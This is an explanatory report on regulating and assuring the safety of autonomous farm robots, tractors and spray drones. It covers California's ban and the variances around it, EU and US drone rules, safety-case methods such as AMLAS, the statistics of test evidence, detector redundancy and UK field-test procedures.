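Cal/OSHA softened its position in August 2024. Hampton (2025), in *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, describes a memo that allows driverless machines where no field workers are present, because an empty field isn't a workplace under the agency's jurisdiction. The memo doesn't cover carts that carry fruit alongside pickers. It does suit GUSS's orchard sprayers, since people have to stay away from the chemicals anyway. One person in a pickup truck at the edge of the orchard can monitor up to eight sprayers. They move at about 2 mph, have lidar and bumpers, and pause within 30 feet of a special vest that supervisors wear.

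The board set up an advisory committee in November 2024. Its staff later presented four options:

- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Require the agency to approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rule for now.

Growers dislike the ban and most of the alternatives. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau, a growers' organisation, argues that regulators should compare autonomous machines with today's tractors rather than with an unachievable ideal. A conventional tractor can roll over on its driver, and a conventional sprayer surrounds its driver with chemicals. Growers also point out that the ban applies only to farms, so a similar machine can mow a park without a driver. Start-ups fear that a year's wait for approval would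 bankrupt them.

Labour representatives worry about job losses and want more information on incidents and near misses before the state opens the fields to robots. Safety experts such as John Shutske of the University of Wisconsin-Madison favour layers of protection, including design standards, geofences, devices that record near misses and a final review of models that will work near people.

The growers are right to compare autonomous tractors with ordinary ones, but there isn't enough data to do so yet. The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident records don't separate them from ordinary ones. The growers' examples also mostly concern drivers, who clearly benefit from leaving the cab. Pickers on foot nearby don't get that benefit, and a detector might miss them. The ban prevents the ordinary field use that would produce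 the missing data.

A 2026 compromise would have addressed this by allowing autonomous equipment on farms across the state and requiring reports on its use, including injuries and displaced workers. The legislature left it out of the employment bill it passed on 31 August, and California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) attributes the omission to opposition from labour groups. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists the advisory committee's last meeting as August 2025, with no date for another. The 1977 rule therefore still applies, so a grower can use a driverless machine in an empty field, or a company can apply for a variance, which is a case-by-case exception. According to Agri-Pulse, only Monarch had obtained one by the time of the staff report.

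### Rules for farm drones

European drone law sorts flights by risk. The lightest rules cover drones under 25 kg that stay in the pilot's sight and don't drop anything. Spraying is dropping something, and DJI's T100 weighs 75 kg even when empty, so its operator generally needs an authorisation in the "specific" category. The usual route to one is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. In outline, the operator:

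1. Scores the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
2. Lowers that score where possible, for example by limiting the harm a crash would do.
3. Scores the chance of meeting other aircraft.
4. Combines the results into a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the authority expects on design, maintenance, procedures and crew training.

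SORA concentrates on harm to people on the ground and in other aircraft, so closing a field to the public can do more for an application than a better camera. A wire matters mainly because hitting it could bring the drone down on someone, and no general requirement specifies the thickness of wire that a spraying drone must detect. While the drone is in sight, the pilot can watch for other aircraft. Beyond visual range, the operator needs another way to avoid them, and it must be more reliable where there is more air traffic.

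American rules also rely heavily on the pilot. Under the FAA's Part 107, which covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), a certified remote pilot must check for people and ground hazards before take-off. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Part 137 also requires a certificate for spraying. Heavier models such as the T100 need an exemption, which comes with its own conditions. None of these general rules requires the drone to sense obstacles.

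In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, including flights by farm drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Instead of a pilot at the controls, a "flight coordinator" would oversee a largely automated aircraft, and manufacturers would declare that their aircraft met accepted standards. The proposed provisions on detecting and avoiding traffic covered other aircraft, so they would not establish whether a spray drone can detect a wire. Final rules often differ from proposals, and operators have to follow the rules in force.

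In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels, Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center suggest using SORA to make learned components easier to approve. Traditional aviation certification relies on failure rates, which nobody can yet supply for a neural network. SORA instead sets operating limits, such as where and how the drone may fly. The researchers note that these limits resemble a network's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, and propose that a conventional monitor, simple enough to certify, should enforce both. A developer could then use a network that works only by day and in certain phases of flight, because the monitor would respond whenever the drone left those conditions.

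This would make approval easier without certifying the network line by line, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to contain an untrusted function this way. Such containment works best when the main danger is leaving the permitted conditions. But in the same institute's flight tests, the detector missed some mannequins even while the drone was within every limit, so an authority would need separate evidence about such misses.

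## What evidence would show that the whole system is safe enough?

A robot with an excellent detector can still hit someone because its brakes are slow or an operator restarts it too early. Test scores for the separate parts don't show whether the whole machine is safe. Engineers therefore usually present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument like the one Drone Ag wrote for its spraying drones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this the most widely used approach for autonomous systems in safety-critical work. Developers must get the safety case approved before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system operates.

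### Taking one claim apart

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety arguments for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their arguments consist of claims, evidence, and reasoning that explains why the evidence justifies the claims, with any unjustified claim counted as an assumption.

"The rover stops before touching a person" is too vague to test, so engineers first need to add conditions and a number. For example, they could claim that on level ground, in daylight, in a crop up to 20 cm tall and at up to 1.2 metres per second, the rover touches fewer than one in 10,000 of the people in its path. Performance level d would require that rate of a rover that meets someone once every 100 hours, as in the previous section. Engineers can then divide the claim into parts. The distances below are invented, but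 they fit the Grillon's calculated stopping distances.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | Reports a person at least 2 m ahead | Recall for each pose, in fields that were not used for training | Only a few test images show people lying down |
| Safety lidar | Reports anything 16 cm or more above the crop at 2 m | A proof from the beam geometry | Dust stops the beams |
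| Runtime monitor | Slows or stops the rover when the camera's view is too poor | Trials with mud, glare and fog | Mud covers only one corner of the lens |
| Safety envelope | 2 m is enough to stop, even if the person walks towards the rover | The stopping formula and measured delays | The person runs |
| Brakes | Stop the rover within 63 cm of a command to stop, delay included | Braking trials at full weight on wet soil | The brakes wear during the season |
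| Remote operator | Never restarts the rover while someone is in front of it | Error rate on old pictures known to contain people | The picture doesn't show the person |

The lidar claim is the easiest to prove, because the formula Bansal and colleagues use gives the lowest obstacle the sensor must detect at each distance. But the claim doesn't cover someone lying in a 20 cm crop, who might rise only 5 cm above the plants, so the safety case relies on the camera to detect that person.

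Bloomfield and colleagues call the entries in the last column *defeaters*. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a log of the rover driving towards a kneeling worker. Others only undermine the evidence, such as the discovery that the test images came from the same field as the training images. Engineers can respond by collecting more evidence, simplifying the design, changing the argument or narrowing the claim, as the 20 cm crop limit does.

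The case also needs an argument that the parts together are safe enough. The rover touches someone if nothing detects them in time, if it detects them but can't stop, or if it restarts while they are still there. The chances of these failures roughly add together, and the total must not exceed the permitted one in 10,000. If braking failures and bad restarts account for half of that, detection may fail for only one person in 20,000.

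### How AMLAS builds the detector's part of the case

Adelard's templates mostly concern the shape of the argument. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, ties the argument to the steps of developing a network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through its six stages for a stop-sign detector:

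1. Define what the component does, where it will work and which safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Turn those requirements into measurable targets for the network.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the network, and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the network on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it on the real machine, test it there and keep monitoring it.

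To set the target, the engineers first decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car passes over that distance to get a permitted miss rate per sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so they then work out how many of those the detector must get right for the car to stop in time. In the example, the detector must find the stop sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres of it.

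If engineers average the 95% over all signs, a detector could pass by finding the same 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. A requirement for a rover should therefore limit both the average miss rate and the longest run of misses as the rover approaches a person.

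In the third stage, developers check four properties of the data. For a rover, the images are relevant if they come from a camera and fields similar to the rover's, and complete if they cover the expected combinations of light, weather and crop. They are accurate if the labels are right, including those for half-hidden people, and balanced if they contain enough kneeling workers.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. This helps expose weaknesses, but recall on a deliberately hard test set isn't an estimate of recall in the field. To estimate that, the rover's makers would need a second set of images that reflects how often people stand, kneel and lie down there.

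The final stage catches problems that appear only on the robot. Onboard computers often run a lighter version of the network that stores its numbers less precisely, so developers have to repeat the verification on the robot's own hardware.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component of a car's pedestrian emergency-braking system and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. A complete set of documents can still support a weak claim. The hardest questions for a farm robot are among those that Paterson and colleagues list as open: how to define precise safety metrics, how to justify the data requirements and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

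AMLAS covers only the learned component. The University of York's separate eight-stage guidance, SACE, covers the whole system in its surroundings (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*). Both are meant for any industry. According to the university's *Agriculture* page, its wider collection of assurance guidance has no entries based on agricultural research.

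### How many encounters does a test need?

Suppose the rover meets n people and detects all of them. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the first row of the table uses the exact formula.

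| Encounters without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To demonstrate a miss rate below one in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If they plan to allow one miss, they need about 47,000.

A rover that meets someone once every 100 hours would need 3 million hours of normal work to collect 30,000 encounters. A team that staged one encounter every two minutes, eight hours a day, would finish in 125 days. But it would probably use the same few volunteers and dummies in the same few fields, so the result would be weak evidence about encounters with anyone else.

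Earlier evidence can reduce the number of clean encounters needed. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a statistical method for self-driving cars, conservative Bayesian inference, which starts with a limited belief about the failure rate and assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. If an engineer is already 90% sure that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000, she needs about 830 clean encounters, instead of 3,000, to be 95% sure that it is at most one in 1,000. If she is only 10% sure at the start, she needs about 5,700.

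The saving therefore depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. Careful development is a reason for confidence, but 34 pieces of evidence are hard to turn into a percentage, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic.

### Why video frames are not separate encounters

The same grass can hide a person in every frame of an encounter, so the frames can't be counted as independent tests. A rover that approaches someone for five seconds at ten frames a second takes 50 pictures of them, or 30,000 over 600 encounters. Even if it misses nobody, the bound must be calculated from the 600 encounters rather than the 30,000 pictures. At 95% confidence, that gives a miss rate of at most 3/600, or one person in 200, instead of one in 10,000.

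Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If there are m frames of each person and the results for any two of them have a correlation of r, the number of frames should be divided by

1 + (m − 1)r

With 50 frames per person and a correlation of 0.9 between frames of the same person, 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 665 independent frames, only slightly more than the number of people (600).

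Bloomfield and colleagues noticed signs of such clustering in published results for pedestrian tracking. One of the best trackers missed about 24% of individual sightings and lost 22% of the pedestrians for most of the time they were in view. If the misses had been scattered randomly over the frames, it would have lost almost nobody for that long. They conclude that this casts doubt on the safety gained from having many frames in which to detect someone.

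Encounters can also be related. A hundred approaches to one volunteer on one afternoon share the same clothes, light and crop, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred approaches to different people in different fields. Test reports should give the number of people, fields and days as well as the number of runs.

### What a second channel adds

Redundant sensors could avoid the need for enormous tests if their misses were shown to be independent, but that is difficult to show. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only 0.01% of the time. A few hundred encounters are enough to support each sensor's 1% miss rate.

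Let q be each channel's miss rate, and let β be the share of those misses that have a common cause, such as dust or tall crop. The chance that both channels miss is then

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

Common causes double the combined miss rate even when they account for only 1% of each channel's misses. If they account for 10%, the pair misses about one person in 900, which is eleven times the target for the rover. Adding a third channel that fails for the same reasons would reduce the miss rate only from 0.11% to 0.10%.

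Majority voting among sensors also relies on their errors being independent. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But they point out that all five may consistently miss an object that was absent from the training data.

Engineers can look for common causes by studying the people whom one channel missed. In 3,000 staged encounters, a camera with a 1% miss rate would miss about 30 people. If the lidar detected all 30, engineers could be 95% sure that it misses fewer than about 10% of such people. Both channels could therefore still miss the same person in up to about 0.1% of encounters, which is the bound that 3/n gives for 3,000 encounters without a joint miss. Redundancy makes the robot safer, but it doesn't make a very low combined miss rate much easier to prove by testing. If the evidence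 isn't strong enough, the makers can reduce the harm with, for example, a lighter machine, a soft bumper or fewer people in the field.

### A model of a strawberry robot

Developers can compare such options in a model before they build anything. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2023) models a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light at night to control mildew. The light can injure people's eyes. An earlier hazard analysis had found that the risk is highest when the robot moves from one row to the next and somebody approaches from the side.

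The model divides the surroundings into a green zone more than 7 metres from the robot, a yellow zone between 3 and 7 metres, and a red zone within 3 metres. If the detector finds someone in the green or yellow zone, the robot pauses. The model counts an injury if a person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows.

The researchers assumed three kinds of behaviour. A determined person always keeps approaching. Someone who is aware of the danger has a 50% chance of entering the green zone, then a 50% chance of going on to the yellow zone, then a 30% chance of going on to the red zone. For a less aware person, the chances are 70%, 70% and 50%. Multiplying each set of chances gives a 7.5% chance that the aware person walks straight up to the robot and a 24.5% chance that the less aware person does.

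A program called PRISM then worked through every possible sequence of events and calculated the probability of an injury.

| Detector | Assumed accuracy, green zone | Assumed accuracy, yellow zone | Probability of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0 | 0 | Above 0.1 |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | Above 0.01 |
| High-performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | About a hundredth of the risk with no detector |

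The researchers equate the normal detector's tenfold reduction in risk with safety integrity level 1, and the better detector's hundredfold reduction with level 2. But they assumed the detectors' accuracies and the human behaviour instead of measuring them. A real detector would not qualify for either level on this evidence, because it doesn't cover the detector's actual miss rate, hardware or software.

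The model also assumes, optimistically, that the detector has an independent chance at each time step, so a person it misses once is no harder to find the next time. Each probability applies to a particular moment in the simulation, so it isn't the chance of an injury over a season.

The model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting injuries. With these inputs, making people more aware of the danger reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level. Better detection reduced it much more. A developer who had measured how workers behave around the robot could use those figures in the same model.

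### From hazard analysis to a working controller

*A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) covers the strawberry robot from hazard analysis to operation. The robot's controller responds to each detection according to the zone and whether the person is trained.

| Person | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down | Turn off the light and stop |
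| Untrained | Sound an alert and slow down | Turn off the light and stop | Turn off the light and stop |

The researchers wrote these rules in a formal language and used a model checker to prove that the controller always completes the right action within two time units of a detection. The proof applies only after a detection, so it doesn't cover anyone the camera misses.

The rules also depend on the perception software to distinguish trained workers from visitors. If it labels a visitor as trained, the robot slows down but keeps its light on until the visitor is within 3 metres. The controller would be following its rules, so the proof would still hold. A safer design would treat everyone as untrained unless something more reliable than a camera, such as an electronic badge, identified them as trained.

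In laboratory tests, the robot's network reached 94% classification accuracy. The researchers compare this with a 70% threshold from their earlier modelling, but that threshold depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave. Laboratory classification accuracy is also weak evidence of how well the network would detect people in a dark polytunnel.

The workflow continues after deployment. Software turns the written requirements into runtime monitors, and the researchers intend to use near misses and unexpected events to correct their models. They regard performance in real operation as the final test of the method.

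### What the UK's farm-robot tests cover

Physical tests can replace some of those assumptions with measurements. The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) brings together two universities and two technology centres to develop standards and tests for British farm robots, according to the University of Lincoln's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025). Under its 2025 procedures for testing whether robots detect people, a robot must pass each test before attempting the next.

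The first, ARRNet's *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests* (2025), runs the detector on recorded images and counts the people it finds and misses in each frame. It sets no pass mark, though it suggests 90% precision and 90% recall as possible targets. The second, ARRNet's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), keeps the robot stationary while dummies, objects and real adults appear in front of it. The adults may carry things or be partly hidden. An observer records the share of trials in which the robot reports a detection.

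In the third, ARRNet's *Safety: Stopping and Collision Avoidance Tests* (2025), the robot drives itself at about 0.5 to 1 metre per second towards a dummy, trolley or cardboard box. It must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within half a second, stay at least 30 cm away and never collide.

Testers have to repeat each trial at least five times. With only five runs, a robot must detect the obstacle every time to meet the 95% requirement, but one that misses one dummy in ten would still do that 59% of the time. The test is good at catching a robot that fails often, but five clean runs show only that the miss rate is probably below 45%.

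The test conditions are also fairly easy. The ground is firm and dry, and each trial has only one obstacle. The human dummies stand upright and are 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, so the stopping test doesn't cover children or people who are kneeling or lying down. The light is between 100 and 1,000 lux, which excludes darkness and direct sunshine. The procedures don't require tests involving a standing crop, a dirty lens, a slope or a remote restart.

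Some foreign tests fill these gaps, most importantly the French protocol's use of a dummy of a child lying down. Piovaccari and colleagues describe other examples. The Japanese tractor test includes obstacles behind the machine as well as in front. It also has an optional check that the tractor won't start moving when someone is already in the danger zone, which would be valuable for any robot that restarts remotely. The French fog and rain tests begin with a run without an obstacle, which can reveal whether a robot is reacting to the weather rather than to obstacles.

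ARRNet's tests are an early version. In September 2025, the University of Lincoln invited developers to try nine of the procedures and give feedback, describing the nine as a small sample of what the field will need (University of Lincoln, 2025). Even so, a farmer who hears that a robot has "passed the UK test" could easily overestimate what that means.

### Choosing situations to test

Thirty thousand encounters with adults standing on mown grass would not show whether the rover can detect someone lying in maize. *Situation coverage* measures how much of the variety of real work a set of tests includes. *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, by Proma, Hodge and Alexander, distinguishes two ways to assess it. With macro coverage, engineers check whether the tests as a whole include certain situations. With micro coverage, they watch the system run and note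 the small-scale situations that arise, such as a person disappearing behind a post just as the rover turns.

Engineers can take situations from expert knowledge, standards, recordings of normal work and accident reports, which contain only what has already gone wrong. A search program can also change the conditions until the robot fails, as in the drone simulations described earlier. Proma and colleagues plan to apply situation coverage to a drone that must not land in a mine while somebody is standing on the landing area, but they don't yet report results.

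The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose a rover's makers consider four poses, four crop heights, four kinds of light, three amounts of concealment, three states of the lens and three directions of approach. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. About 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of conditions, such as a lying pose and low sun. But a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a lying pose, low sun and a dirty lens, might not appear in any of them.

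Testing a situation once also doesn't show that the robot handles it reliably. If the makers spread 30,000 encounters evenly over all the combinations, each would get about 17. Even if the robot missed nothing in those 17, the upper bound on its miss rate for that combination would still be 16%. It makes sense to run more of the tests on combinations that are common, or that seem likely to make several sensors fail at once.

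### Creating faults on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers cause failures deliberately, which tests the other protections faster than waiting for the detector to miss someone. They might delete a dummy from the detector's output, freeze the camera image, delay the brake command or cut the connection just after an operator approves a restart. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest basing injected faults on known incidents. For example, engineers could replay the changing labels from the Tempe crash.

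If a detector misses 1% of people, engineers would need about 30,000 encounters to see 300 natural misses. They can instead test the lidar against 300 misses in 300 runs by deleting a test dummy from the detector's output on every run. If the lidar stops the rover every time, it probably fails in fewer than 1% of such cases.

Deleting a detection creates an artificial miss, because the dummy is still standing where the lidar can detect it. A detector may miss a real person because they are lying in the crop, where the lidar can't detect them either. Engineers therefore also need to create the causes of misses, by dirtying the lens, raising dust or laying the dummy among the plants, and check which protections still work.

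### What field logs miss

Normal operation provides the most realistic evidence, but the robot can record only what it detects. If every sensor misses a person beside the row, the log shows an uneventful pass. Bloomfield and colleagues identify a similar problem in records of human drivers taking over from self-driving cars. These records probably understate sensor failures, because a failure may never appear in them if another protection corrects it, or if nobody notices it and it causes no crash.

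During a trial, workers could carry satellite tags to provide a record of where people were that is separate from the robot's own log. Reviewers could then compare each close approach with what the robot reported and count both encounters and misses. They can't get either number from a log of stops alone. The tag record should also include crop height, light, speed and software version, since 1,000 encounters in April are weak evidence of how well the robot will detect people in August.

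Logs can also reveal dangers that nobody considered. Paterson and colleagues cite a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users found that it sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis didn't include this error, so the developers had to revise the analysis. A similar discovery on a farm might be that workers have begun using parked rovers for shade.

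### When the robot or the crop changes

All this evidence concerns a particular machine in particular conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues note that road tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. They think carrying over results from an earlier version of a learned component is probably infeasible, because engineers can't explain the model well enough to know what has changed. A retrained network may find more people overall but miss some that the old version found.

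Not everything has to be repeated, however.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that mostly still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Detector recall, monitor catch rate, joint misses | Braking distance, lidar geometry |
| New crop | Detector recall, monitor false alarms, height hidden from the lidar, how people work nearby | Computer delays, braking on the same soil |
| New camera | Detector recall, monitor thresholds, delays | Braking distance |
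| Heavier tool | Braking distance, width to keep clear | Detector recall, unless the tool blocks or shakes the camera |

Running the new detector on old recordings is an easy first check, particularly for people the previous version detected and the new one misses. But the recordings stop being an independent test if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes them. The monitor also needs retesting, since a better detector's remaining mistakes can be harder to catch.

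Frequent updates make it almost impossible to gather enough experience for a strong statistical claim. If 100 rovers each work 1,000 hours a season and meet a person once every 100 hours, the fleet has 1,000 encounters a season. With no misses, that supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate. If the makers retrain the detector every winter, the count restarts long before it reaches 30,000 encounters.

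Keeping the old version can also be risky, because it may have a known flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, and releasing changes in stages. A maker could first run the new detector alongside the old one without letting it control anything, then install it on a few supervised rovers. Robots will then be running different versions, so the maker has to know which version each robot runs and which evidence applies to that version.

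Evidence can also stop applying because the crop has grown, even if nobody has changed the robot. The claim at the start of this section covers plants up to 20 cm tall, and a growing crop may pass that height within weeks. After that, the rover has to stay out of the field until its makers have evidence for taller plants.
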